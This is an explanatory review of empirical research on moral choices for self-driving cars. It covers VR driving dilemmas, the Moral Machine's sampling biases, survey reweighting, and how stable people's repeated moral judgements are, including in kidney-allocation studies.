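Whether people's choices in VR match their survey answers also depends on the dilemma. In one VR experiment, about nine in ten people diverted the trolley when that was all they had to do, the same share as on paper. Steering a car between lanes is more like diverting a trolley than pushing a man to his death, so the footbridge result is weak evidence that drivers would contradict their own survey answers.

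### One experiment from headset to data

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. The car had no brakes, and participants could only switch between two lanes with the arrow keys. An obstacle emerged from a wall of fog in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. The 17 kinds of obstacle included objects, animals, people and groups.

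Each participant made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. A rising tone signalled how much time was left. The controls stopped working about 15 metres before impact, and the scene froze and went black just before the collision.

Sütfeld and colleagues excluded four people, leaving 909 choices at each speed. They excluded three of them because more than half of their choices contradicted the model's predictions. This makes the model look more accurate than it is, though excluding three people could hardly have raised its accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

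The researchers compared three models. The first has a separate preference for each of the 153 possible pairs. The second gives each obstacle a single value, as in the Bradley–Terry model, with small adjustments for the starting lane and for an overall preference for left or right. A boy has a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the boy is predicted to survive about 65% of the time when a driver must choose between them. The third model has one value for each of five categories: empty lane, objects, animals, humans and groups.

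| Model | Correct predictions, four seconds | Correct predictions, one second |
|---|---|---|
| One preference per pair | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value per obstacle | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value per category | 91.2% | 80.5% |

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that single values describe such choices well. The models of the Moral Machine data were right only about three-quarters of the time, but those choices were harder to predict. Many of the pairs in the driving experiment set a person against an object or an animal, and almost everyone agrees about those. The category model did about as well as the obstacle model, so the experiment provides little evidence that participants valued some people above others.

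The experiment was also too small to show that a single value for each obstacle is enough. With about six choices per pair, the pair model was fitted mostly to noise, so it would have done badly even if some pairs were real exceptions. For example, the obstacle model predicts that participants would slightly favour a man over a woman, but in the five direct comparisons at the slower speed they hit the man four times. Five choices are too few to tell whether this pair is a real exception, and Sütfeld and colleagues advise caution about them.

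### The effect of time pressure

The trials with an empty lane show how often participants made mistakes, since nobody would hit an obstacle on purpose when the other lane was free. Participants hit the obstacle in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to choose and in 12.0% when they had one second. The range of the obstacles' values was also half as wide with one second as with four.

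This could mean that people care less about the difference between a person and an animal when they are rushed, or that they press the wrong key more often. Sütfeld and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A rough calculation suggests that mistakes could account for most of the drop in the obstacle model's accuracy, from about 92% to 81%. If participants kept the same preferences but pressed the wrong key in 12.0% of all trials instead of 2.8%, accuracy would fall to about 84%.

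Pucci and Gagliardi also describe a driving experiment in which 32 people had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they could hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43% spared the five. When they could avoid everyone, 62.5% missed the five. There is no moral reason to hit five people when the way past them is clear, so the figure in the first case is probably low because participants failed to see or steer in time.

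In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of time pressure from that of the headset. In their first study, 43 people wore headsets and had about four seconds per choice, while 42 used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw some dilemmas as lifelike scenes and others as text. In the second study, 93 people wore headsets and had either about four seconds or 1.2 to 1.6 seconds per choice.

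Across these conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time, women and girls about 60%, and elderly people about 10%. Severe time pressure weakened the preference for the young. The headset made no clear difference, but the estimates for age are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Four seconds seems to be enough for most people, because participants without a time limit made 72% to 82% of their choices within that time.

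Lifelike scenes can also introduce confusion. In the second study, participants valued elderly people more highly in the scenes than in the text. Some said they took longer to tell elderly figures from younger adults in the scenes, so they may have spared people they did not recognise as old.

### Numbers, age and self-sacrifice

*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) used a similar set-up with a four-second limit and analysed the choices of 189 people. When one adult stood in one lane and two or six in the other, 7 of the 189 drove into the larger group. When the choice was between one adult and four, 12 did.

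Participants also tended to spare the younger person. A child is smaller than an adult, so Faulhaber and colleagues added a kneeling man the same height as the child. Participants still preferred to save the child, which suggests they were not just reacting to size. But they spared the kneeling man more often than a standing man, so posture had some influence.

Putting the single adult on the pavement made little difference. Most participants still drove onto the pavement to save a larger group, most consistently when the group had at least three people.

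In the last part, participants could save between two and seven pedestrians by driving off a cliff. In the best-fitting model, people switched to self-sacrifice between four and five pedestrians. Faulhaber and colleagues also report that about half of the participants were willing to die for "only one avatar", though the smallest group in their design had two. Pucci and Gagliardi give a self-sacrifice rate of 70% for groups of five to seven, from a study with the same number of participants.

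Driving off a virtual cliff carries no physical risk, so these figures may greatly overstate how many people would do it in a real car. Some participants thought the car, at 36 km/h, was too slow to kill anyone, so they drove into the pedestrians to stop it before the cliff. The experiment counted this as sacrificing the group, but these participants were trying to keep everyone alive and had no brake pedal to show it.

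### Inside and outside the car

In the survey experiments by Mayer and colleagues, people's choices depended on whether they imagined being a passenger or a pedestrian. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 184 people in VR. Participants could look around but not steer. They watched a car take each of two courses and then chose the more acceptable one. Each participant saw every accident from a single position, as a passenger, a pedestrian in one of the two groups, or an observer. The car had a human driver for some participants and drove itself for others.

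| Who is at risk | Course participants preferred | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Children, or twice as many adults | Towards the adults | 71% |
| Pedestrians on the pavement, or twice as many on the road | Towards the pavement | 84% |
| Two pedestrians, or two occupants who would hit a parked van | Towards the van | 99% |
| Two pedestrians, or two occupants who would go over a cliff | Towards the cliff | 53% |

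Participants' position clearly affected their choices only in the cliff scenario. The odds of preferring the cliff were about five times as high among observers as among passengers, and over three times as high among pedestrians. Passengers did not show this self-protection in the parked-van scenario, probably because participants thought the occupants would survive.

Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 67 for the van but only 44 for the cliff. In the choice between children and adults, observers were among the least confident, at about 36, even though they had nothing at stake.

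The VR study found no significant difference between judgements of human drivers and of self-driving cars. Kallioinen and colleagues tested this again online with 368 people, who watched short animations. The car could stay on course and hit between one and four pedestrians, or swerve into a single pedestrian or a passing freight train. When the train endangered the car's occupant, participants became significantly more willing for a self-driving car to swerve once there were two pedestrians ahead. For a human driver, this happened at three pedestrians among participants who saw the accident from inside the car, and at four among observers.

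Kallioinen and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that people want self-driving cars to minimise harm more than they want human drivers to. The online study also found no overall difference between the two kinds of driver, and the conclusion depends on the point at which a change became statistically significant in groups of around 46 people. According to *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, several other studies suggest that people want humans and machines to make similar choices in these dilemmas.

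### Ordinary driving instead of fatal dilemmas

Dario Cecchini, Veljko Dubljević and colleagues want research on traffic ethics to pay more attention to everyday decisions, such as whether to speed up at a yellow light or let someone merge. *Goodness behind a wheel* uses realistic traffic simulations and considers three parts of a moral judgement: the agent, the deed and the consequences. For example, a driver who runs a red light may be taking an injured passenger to hospital or may just be impatient, and may or may not hit another car. If researchers vary these details separately, they can find out whether people think a good motive excuses breaking the rule, and whether they still object when nobody gets hurt.

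One reason to use simulations is that readers with different backgrounds may imagine the same written scene differently. If the questions are about everyday driving, researchers could also compare people's judgements with recordings of how they drive. Judgements about motives are harder to apply to machines, because a self-driving car is never impatient. But programmers still have to decide when a car may break a traffic rule, and a question about a red light is more relevant to that decision than a question about a cliff.

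### How far to trust a virtual driver

The experiments by Sütfeld, Faulhaber, Kallioinen and their colleagues all come from Osnabrück University in Germany. Their agreement on many points is weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be, because the experiments share several researchers and recruited many of their participants at or around the university. The average age was 24 in Faulhaber's experiment and between 21 and 23 in Sütfeld's 2019 studies. Other driving experiments in Pucci and Gagliardi's review had only 15, 17 or 20 participants.

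VR experiments also exclude some people whose views matter. Faulhaber and colleagues lost 15 of their 216 recruits because of nausea or objections to the experiment. The results therefore omit anyone who refused to run over a virtual person, even though that refusal may reflect a firm moral view.

Participants in VR experiments know that nobody will really die. Pucci and Gagliardi report criticism that Sütfeld's 2017 experiment gave participants no reason for being in the car, had them steer with a keyboard, and sounded a tone when it was time to choose. Better equipment could fix these faults, but a more convincing simulation would be more likely to traumatise people. Some ethicists hold that it is wrong to give people an experience in a virtual world that feels real if it would be wrong to give it to them in reality. On this view, researchers may simulate fatal dilemmas only if participants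 don't fully believe in them.

Even a perfect simulation of a human driver might be a poor guide for a self-driving car. Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) argue that moral judgements depend on context, so a car's rules should follow the decisions people make in the same context. Keeling (2017), in a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objects to this way of deciding how a car should distribute harm. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) reply in *Response*, describing their experiment as a contribution to the discussion.

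The argument from context is reasonable for what a driver can see, such as a child's size or a pedestrian on the pavement. It is much weaker for time pressure because, as Awad and colleagues pointed out, a programmer has time to think. Sütfeld and colleagues themselves treat the errors people made when they had one second to respond as a reason to let algorithms decide.

The two roles can also lead to different choices. Kallioinen and colleagues cite an experiment by Luzuriaga, Heras and Kunze in which people programming a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than people driving in a simulator. The programmers' decision is closer to the one a manufacturer faces, but they may have found it easier to endanger the occupants because they were not in the car themselves.

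Researchers can give participants both a lifelike scene and time to think. In a driving simulator study that Sütfeld and colleagues describe in their 2019 article, participants could see the people ahead from the driver's seat. The scene froze at the moment of decision and text on the screen gave further information, so participants did not have to choose between those people in a second.

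## Who answers, and whom the answers represent

The participants in the virtual-reality experiments were young, and the Moral Machine's players were self-selected. Neither group was a cross-section of the public, so what influenced their choices might not influence other people's.

### The Moral Machine's volunteers

About 70% of the players who completed the optional survey were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Only about a fifth of players completed the survey, but Awad and colleagues found that the survey takers' choices were similar to everyone else's.

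Awad and colleagues treat the players as representative of likely early buyers of self-driving cars. Only 28% of the players are women, so this assumes that the same is true of those buyers. They concede that the assumption is hard to check. The argument is also close to circular, since any group of players represents the kind of people who play.

The worldwide results also depend on how many people from each country took part. Among the countries analyzed, the one with the most respondents had over 4,000 times as many as the one with the fewest, and roughly that much more influence. Awad and colleagues consider two alternatives. Counting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much say as India, while weighting countries by population would let a few very large ones dominate. They regard all three methods as justifiable but open to criticism.

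### Reweighting the American players

Post-stratification means reweighting a sample so that its demographic make-up matches the population's. Awad and colleagues tried it on the American players who had taken the survey. They sorted these players into 300 cells, using six age groups, two sexes, five income levels and five education levels, and compared the players with 15 million census records. The players filled 280 cells. The other 20 contained less than 4% of the people in the census data, so the researchers dropped them. They weighted each player by their cell's share of the census data divided by its share of the players.

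An invented example with two cells shows how this works:

| | Share of players | Share of population | Weight | Players who spare the child | Everyone who would |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 80% | 70% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 60% | 40% |

Without weights, 76% of players spare the child. Weighting each older player four times as much as a younger one lowers the figure to 70%. This is still well above the true population figure of 55%, because in both age groups people who play are more likely to spare the child than people who don't. Researchers could not discover this from the website's data, since the last column includes people who never visited.

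Reweighting the real data noticeably changed only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The five strongest effects hardly changed and stayed in the same order. This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not produce the main results by itself. Reweighting should have little effect if men and women mostly agree. Men were about 6 percentage points less inclined to spare females, so raising women's share of the sample from 28% to 50% would change the overall figure by only about 1.3 points.

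The check gives no evidence that players resemble non-players. If both age groups of players in the example had spared the child 76% of the time, reweighting would not have changed the estimate, which would still have been 21 points too high. A 25-year-old graduate who enjoys the game may think differently from one who finds it disgusting and leaves. Awad and colleagues call the assumption that two such people think alike a strong one. They add that the other 129 countries would each need their own check.

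### Why more players do not help

A larger sample reduces random error, the chance variation between one sample and the next. It does not reduce selection bias, the error that arises when people who take part differ from those who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares sampling to tasting soup: a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size, provided that someone has stirred it. Meng shows that the error in a sample average is always the product of three terms:

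error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and giving a particular answer, f is the fraction of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average.

Using a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005. If 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, had answered with the same correlation, the error would have been 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people would have been equally accurate. The usual margin of error, which ignores selection bias, would have been less than 0.1 percentage points.

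The Moral Machine also had about 2.3 million players, but they were only about one in 2,200 of the world's adults. If the correlation between playing and wanting cars to spare the young were 0.005, the estimate for the world would be off by about 12 percentage points. Nobody knows the real correlation. Pollsters can check their figures against an election result, but there is no official count of how many people want cars to spare the young.

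Vaccination surveys can be checked against official records. Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points by May 2021. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the Facebook survey in India, with about 25,000 respondents a week, was 37 points too high on average, even after weighting. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week, designed as a probability sample, was 14 points too high.

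Yang and colleagues also found that the American Facebook survey estimated changes over time and differences between men and women more accurately than the overall vaccination rate. If selection distorts two figures in the same way, subtracting one from the other removes much of the distortion. The Moral Machine's comparisons between men and women may therefore be more reliable than its overall percentages. Comparisons between countries are riskier, because different kinds of people go online in different places. Women were 56% of active Facebook users in the United States but only 24% in India.

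### Paid panels and quota samples

Researchers can control the make-up of a sample better if they pay a company to recruit it. In a quota sample, the company sets a target for each group, such as women over 60, and stops accepting people from that group once it has enough. Krügel and Uhl used a quota sample in their German study of lane positions. Quotas have the same weakness as post-stratification, because people who sign up to answer surveys may differ from others of the same age and sex.

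Many studies of self-driving cars use paid participants without such quotas. Takaguchi and colleagues recruited Britons through one online platform and Japanese participants through another, taking whoever was easiest to reach, so some of the differences they found between the two countries may be differences between the platforms' users. In Sui's Chinese study, participants received about 30 US cents each, and 44% were between 18 and 30.

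Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, took more care over their sample. They invited 2,500 members of a Swedish research panel, stratified by sex, age and education, and analysed the answers of the 1,317 who made at least one choice. The respondents' average age was 49, the same as in the adult population, and 54% were men. However, 23% had spent at least three years at university, compared with 18% of the population, and 2% were unemployed, compared with 7%.

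The participants read that a rock had fallen in front of a self-driving car. The car could hit the rock and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill people on a pedestrian crossing. There were one to five people in each group, and every participant judged ten combinations. Habla and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three versions:

| Pedestrians | Choices that spared them |
|---|---|
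| Adults crossing legally | 78% |
| Adults crossing against a red light | 61% |
| Children crossing legally | 89% |

When the groups differed in size, respondents saved the larger one in about two-thirds of choices. The Swedish results show the same preferences as the Moral Machine for saving more lives, the young and people who obey the signal, so these preferences are not limited to people who play moral games online. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark, also found that people favoured children and were more willing to sacrifice jaywalkers.

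The Swedish participants favoured pedestrians much more strongly than the Moral Machine's players did. The sample could explain this, especially as the preference for pedestrians was the one that changed when Awad and colleagues reweighted their American data. But in the Swedish survey, sparing the pedestrians always meant not swerving, so the participants may partly have been objecting to swerving. When there was one pedestrian, the average participant wanted the car to swerve only if it had about four or more passengers.

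### Trolley problems in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a page with three traditional trolley problems. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people who completed all three between June 2017 and March 2019. They included only countries with at least 200 such people. In each case, one person's death would save five:

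| Case | How the one person dies | Average approval across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | On a side track, after someone diverts the trolley | 81% |
| Loop | On a side track that leads back to the five, where the person's body stops the trolley | 72% |
| Footbridge | Pushed off a bridge into the trolley's path | 51% |

In all 42 countries, approval was highest for Switch and lowest for Footbridge. Selection bias is unlikely to explain this order, because the same people judged all three cases. Someone unusually willing to sacrifice one person to save five would tend to approve more of all three cases without changing their order.

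The percentages themselves are less trustworthy. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves in a survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32, and 36% were young, college-educated men. The 51% approval for pushing someone off a bridge is higher than in most earlier studies. Awad and colleagues point out that people born after 1990 are more accepting of such sacrifices, but say other features of their sample may also have contributed.

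Other researchers have found similar patterns with different samples. Awad and colleagues cite a survey with random samples of about 1,000 people each in the United States, China and Russia. Approval was higher for Switch than for Loop in all three countries, and the Chinese participants approved of sacrifice less often than the others in every case. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a later project in which participants in all 45 countries studied supported sacrifice more in the switch case than in the footbridge case. The review also describes a study in a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, where indigenous participants were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good. Such studies are valuable because they include people whom an online survey would mostly miss.

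Awad and colleagues think the shared order probably reflects basic features of human thinking. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they have no evidence for this. The objection is fair, because cultures could also have adopted similar rules about killing for similar practical reasons.

Awad and colleagues suggest that approval of sacrifice varies between countries because people are more cautious about endorsing it where lost friends are hard to replace. Earlier research had found that people distrust those who endorse a sacrifice. Approval correlated at between 0.56 and 0.67 with relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a country form new relationships, but only 23 countries had the necessary data. As with the Moral Machine's other national correlations, neighbouring countries may not be independent evidence.

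### How much countries differ

Attitudes to AI often vary more within countries than between them. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed about 42,000 adults' answers to the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes in 29 countries ask the same questions. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation.

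Differences of this size can still be important. The share of adults worried that AI will take over many jobs ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. By a rough calculation, if countries account for 6% of the variation, a typical country's share is about 11 percentage points from the average.

These questions measured attitudes, such as how comfortable people would be in a driverless car, not choices between outcomes in a dilemma. Someone who would never ride in such a car may still want it to save the larger group. But country also leaves most of the variation in Moral Machine choices unexplained. Players spared humans over pets about 65% of the time in the countries with the weakest preference and 85% in those with the strongest. Even if half the players came from each of these two groups, knowing their country would explain only about 5% of the variation in single choices.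 Some of the rest comes from differences between the dilemmas and from careless clicks rather than from deep moral disagreement.

National differences matter most when opinion is closely divided. Countries can all accept a rule that saves more lives if most people in each one support it, even if the majorities differ in size. Approval of the push in the footbridge case averaged 51% and varied widely between countries, so a rule based on majority opinion would permit it in some countries and forbid it in others.

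Researchers sometimes treat a website's visitors from a country as if they represented its population. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, uses the answers of the Moral Machine's survey takers, grouped by country. Its prompt sensibly tells the model that it is a user of the website. A model that does well on this test can imitate Brazilian users of the site, who may not be typical Brazilians. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* uses the preferences of Moral Machine users as a cultural standard for robots, though these users may not be typical of their cultures either.

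### Whose views should count

Researchers have to choose a population before they can sample it, so better sampling cannot settle whose views should count. They could include every adult in a country, on the grounds that traffic rules apply to everyone. Or they could ask only the people who will buy or ride in self-driving cars. These people pay for the cars, and if they dislike how the cars behave, they may keep driving themselves, which could lead to more deaths.

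The philosopher Jason Millar defends a version of the second view with the tunnel problem, described in *What should AI see?* (2022). A child runs in front of a self-driving car as it approaches a tunnel, and either the child or the passenger must die. Millar argues that the engineer or manufacturer should not make this decision, and that it should take account of the individuals involved. His argument is a good reason not to leave the decision to a company, but a weaker reason to leave it to the passenger, because the child is also involved and has no say.

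A third option is to ask everyone whom the cars put at risk. Kallioinen and colleagues cite the concern that researchers have neglected pedestrians by focusing on the people in the car. Perspective can affect the answers, since Mayer and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice the passenger when they imagined being the pedestrian. Yet some surveys leave out the people most likely to be on foot. *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles* sampled people in nine countries and matched each sample to the population by age, gender and income, but excluded anyone who never drove. That makes sense in a study of potential users, but the sample would be a poor basis for deciding how much risk a car may impose on pedestrians.

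For that decision, the case for including everyone at risk seems strongest, because pedestrians cannot avoid the danger by declining to buy a car. But including everyone is difficult. The Swedish survey accepted only adults, though children are also at risk, as are visitors from abroad. Even a representative sample would contain few wheelchair users, although the assumptions built into a car about how fast people can move out of its way affect them more than most. *What should AI see?* warns that following the majority's moral intuitions can lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities, and that following each region's intuitions can lead to moral relativism.

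## Whether people give the same answer twice

Most of the surveys described so far asked each person each question once, so researchers can't tell whether someone who chose patient A would have chosen patient B the following week. If many people would have switched, a rule based on their answers depends partly on the day they took the survey.

Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who chooses between the same two kidney patients ten times and picks patient A eight times has a stability of 80%. With two options, stability cannot fall below 50%. A person who answered by tossing a coin ten times would score about 62% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. Scores based on only a few repetitions therefore slightly overstate how consistent people are.

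Some studies count how often people depart from their usual answer, and others count how often their answers differ between two occasions. These measures can give different figures for the same person. If someone choosing between two options picks their usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, they depart from it 14% of the time. They give the usual answer twice with probability 0.86², or about 0.74, and the other answer twice with probability 0.14², or about 0.02, so their two answers match about 76% of the time and differ about 24% of the time.

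### Trolley problems a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five. Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again with the characters' names changed, which made the stories harder to recognise. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

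About half the ratings changed, many only slightly. But 8% to 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma (14% on average), crossed the midpoint of the scale, switching from supporting an act to opposing it or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so they were mostly not small shifts by people near the middle.

Just over half of the participants reversed at least one judgement, usually on only one or two of the six dilemmas, so the reversals did not come from a few erratic people. Psychologists sometimes use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one person in seven would get a different label a week later.

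### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether judgements about which of two patients should get a kidney are more stable than judgements in trolley problems, which are about whether to act at all. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second, with the patients and their features in a new order. The results cover the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who answered at least half of the questions.

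Stability was about 99% when one patient had a clearly stronger claim, but lower on the controversial pairs. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work longer hours afterwards, but had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. Participants chose A 53% of the time, and their average stability was 86%. Boerstler and colleagues report that 10% to 18% of answers on controversial pairs changed, although their results for individual pairs range only from about 10% to 14%. Some participants never changed their answers on these pairs, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

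Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with far more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions out of a possible five, about 45 hours apart. People who dropped out or failed the attention checks were probably less careful than those who stayed, so an ordinary survey sample may give less stable answers than this one.

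The patients differed in up to eight features, including the years of life they would gain, their drinking, their criminal record and their time on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared twice in every session:

| Number of pairs | Features favouring each patient | Features that were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Seven against one | None |
| Two | Two against two | Four |
| Two | Four against four | None |

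On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and changed their answers when their reasons conflicted. The amount of information does not explain the instability, because the patients in the most stable pairs differed in all eight features, whereas those in the two-against-two pairs differed in only four. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant and found that choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer.

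### Whether the rule changes too

Six repeated pairs reveal little about how a person decides in general. Both kidney studies therefore also measured model stability, which compares the rules fitted to a person's answers in different sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each session's 60 answers, let the models choose between 10,000 random pairs of patients, and counted how often two models chose the same patient. They then corrected for chance:

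model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by luck, the score is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7.

Two models can disagree even if the person has not changed at all, because 60 answers allow only a rough estimate of anyone's rule. To find out how much this matters, Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always applied one fixed list of priorities, starting with time on the waiting list. They used plain agreement without the correction for chance. These are the averages from their second study:

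| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Different sessions of a simulated person with a fixed rule | 88.6% |
| Different sessions of one real person | 79.6% |
| Different real people | 73.4% |

Real people fell about 20 points short of full agreement, but more than half of this shortfall also appeared in simulated people who were built to be consistent. The remaining 9 points are better evidence that real participants changed how they decided. People probably agree with themselves more than with strangers by a wider margin than the table suggests. Boerstler and colleagues find the small gap surprising, but they compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions. Those models had up to ten times as many answers as the ones used to compare people with themselves, so they contain less estimation error.

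Keswani and colleagues found that models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less (the correlation between time gap and agreement was −0.12). Estimation error should not grow with the gap, so this suggests that people's rules change, but not by much within two weeks.

Instability also makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 147 participants who were in the more stable half on both measures with the 153 who were in the less stable half on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the less stable group. A small language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it predicted every group worse than the individual networks did. Some of this error is unavoidable, because if a person gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, no model can predict more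 than 80% of their answers to it. But predictions for the less stable group also tended to get worse the further a question came after the training data, as one would expect if some of these people were changing their rules.

### Slips, short cuts and changes of mind

A person who changes an answer may have been inattentive, switched to a simpler rule, or reconsidered. A designer needs to respond differently in each case.

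Inattention alone cannot explain the results, because careless people would also slip on the easy pairs, and participants almost never did. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm every choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the closest pair). Inattention may still play some part, since people can decide an easy case at a glance but can miss something important in a hard one. In the larger study, participants who were unstable on both measures answered faster than those whose answers varied but whose fitted rules stayed the same. A designer dealing with slips should ask the question again or use a statistical method that tolerates random errors, and should not treat the latest answer as better than the earlier ones.

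There is good evidence that some people simplified their rules. Among participants with stable answers, Keswani and colleagues found that choices came to depend on fewer features from session to session, while the most important feature gained weight. These people may have taken a shortcut because they were tired or bored, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have learned from practice what they really cared about, which would make their later answers the better guide. Researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that they need to ask people for their reasons. Another test would be to bring participants back after a long break and give them only a few pairs. If the neglected features started to matter again, tiredness would be the more likely explanation.

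Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of their participants a third time to see whether changed judgements lasted, as a real change of mind should. The odds of a reversal in the third round were about five times as high for people who had reversed the same judgement between the first two rounds as for those who had not. Only 16% said that they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People are often poor judges of why they changed an answer, so these reports are not conclusive.

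Stronger evidence comes from political science. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published conjoint experiments on subjects such as immigration and housing, and asked the first question again after four others. On average, respondents chose the same profile 77% of the time, about as often as the person in the opening example. Hardly anyone can have reconsidered their values in those few minutes. In another of their surveys, respondents gave the same answer a week later 79.5% of the time for conjoint questions and 87% to 97% of the time for plain questions about party and policy. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from weighing several features at once, because a slight shift in attention can change a close decision.

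Some people change their minds for good, and a designer should then follow the new view and ask again from time to time. But if someone is only wavering, giving extra weight to their recent answers would discard useful information and make the rule less reliable.

### When the noise cancels

In a large sample, individual errors in ratings on a scale roughly cancel out when measuring overall public opinion, provided that people err upwards as often as downwards. Errors in choices between two options cancel out only partly. Suppose 90% of people favour the younger of two patients, and everyone mistakenly chooses the option they don't favour 14% of the time. The majority loses 12.6 percentage points to errors and gains only 1.4 from the minority's errors, so the survey result is 78.8%. A larger sample would not bring the figure any closer to 90%.

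Clayton and colleagues show that random errors of this kind multiply an AMCE by 1 − 2τ, where τ is the probability of an error. If τ is 14%, the measured effect is 72% of its true size. If Moral Machine players erred at this rate, the effect of 0.49 for age would have been about 0.68 without the errors. Random errors do not change which side has the majority, and if they are equally common for every attribute, they also do not change the order of the effects.

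For the kidney pair that split 53% to 47%, a sample of 52 people is too small to establish that patient A was the more popular choice. Boerstler and colleagues argue that the participants' instability makes this hard to be sure of, but that is a weaker reason for doubt. If the errors were random, correcting for them would raise A's share to about 54%.

Clayton and colleagues recommend repeating one question to estimate the error rate τ and dividing the effect by 1 − 2τ. The correction assumes that errors are about equally common whatever the profiles look like, which was close to true in their political surveys but not in the kidney studies. Applying an error rate of 14% to an easy pair on which 99% of answers agreed would give a corrected majority of 118%. Surveys that mix obvious cases with hard ones need separate error rates for each.

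Inconsistent answers can also distort comparisons between groups. Clayton and colleagues often found younger people and men to be less consistent, which makes their preferences look weaker than they are. When they corrected 1,870 differences between groups, about 5% changed direction. Similarly, a country whose players clicked more carelessly would seem to have weaker preferences on every attribute, even if its people held the same views as everyone else.

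Errors that favour one answer are worse, because they can create a majority that does not exist. Suppose opinion is evenly divided between saving a young patient and an old one. If people who favour the old patient choose the young one by mistake 20% of the time, and the opposite mistake happens 5% of the time, measured support for the young patient will be about 57.5%, however many people answer. Such mistakes are plausible. In one of the virtual-reality experiments, some participants had trouble recognising elderly figures as old, which could only have made the preference for the young look weaker. Tired respondents who look only at the most prominent feature would inflate its importance.

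Averaging across people doesn't help when a rule is meant to follow one person's values, as in a tool that advises a particular doctor. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line, and that people are least stable on these cases. Asking each close question three times and keeping the more common answer would recover the usual answer about 95% of the time for someone with a stability of 86%, if the errors were independent. Without this repetition, a few uncharacteristic answers on close pairs could shift the fitted rule, and the tool would keep giving the doctor the wrong advice about similar patients.

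## Indecision and conflicting priorities behind forced answers

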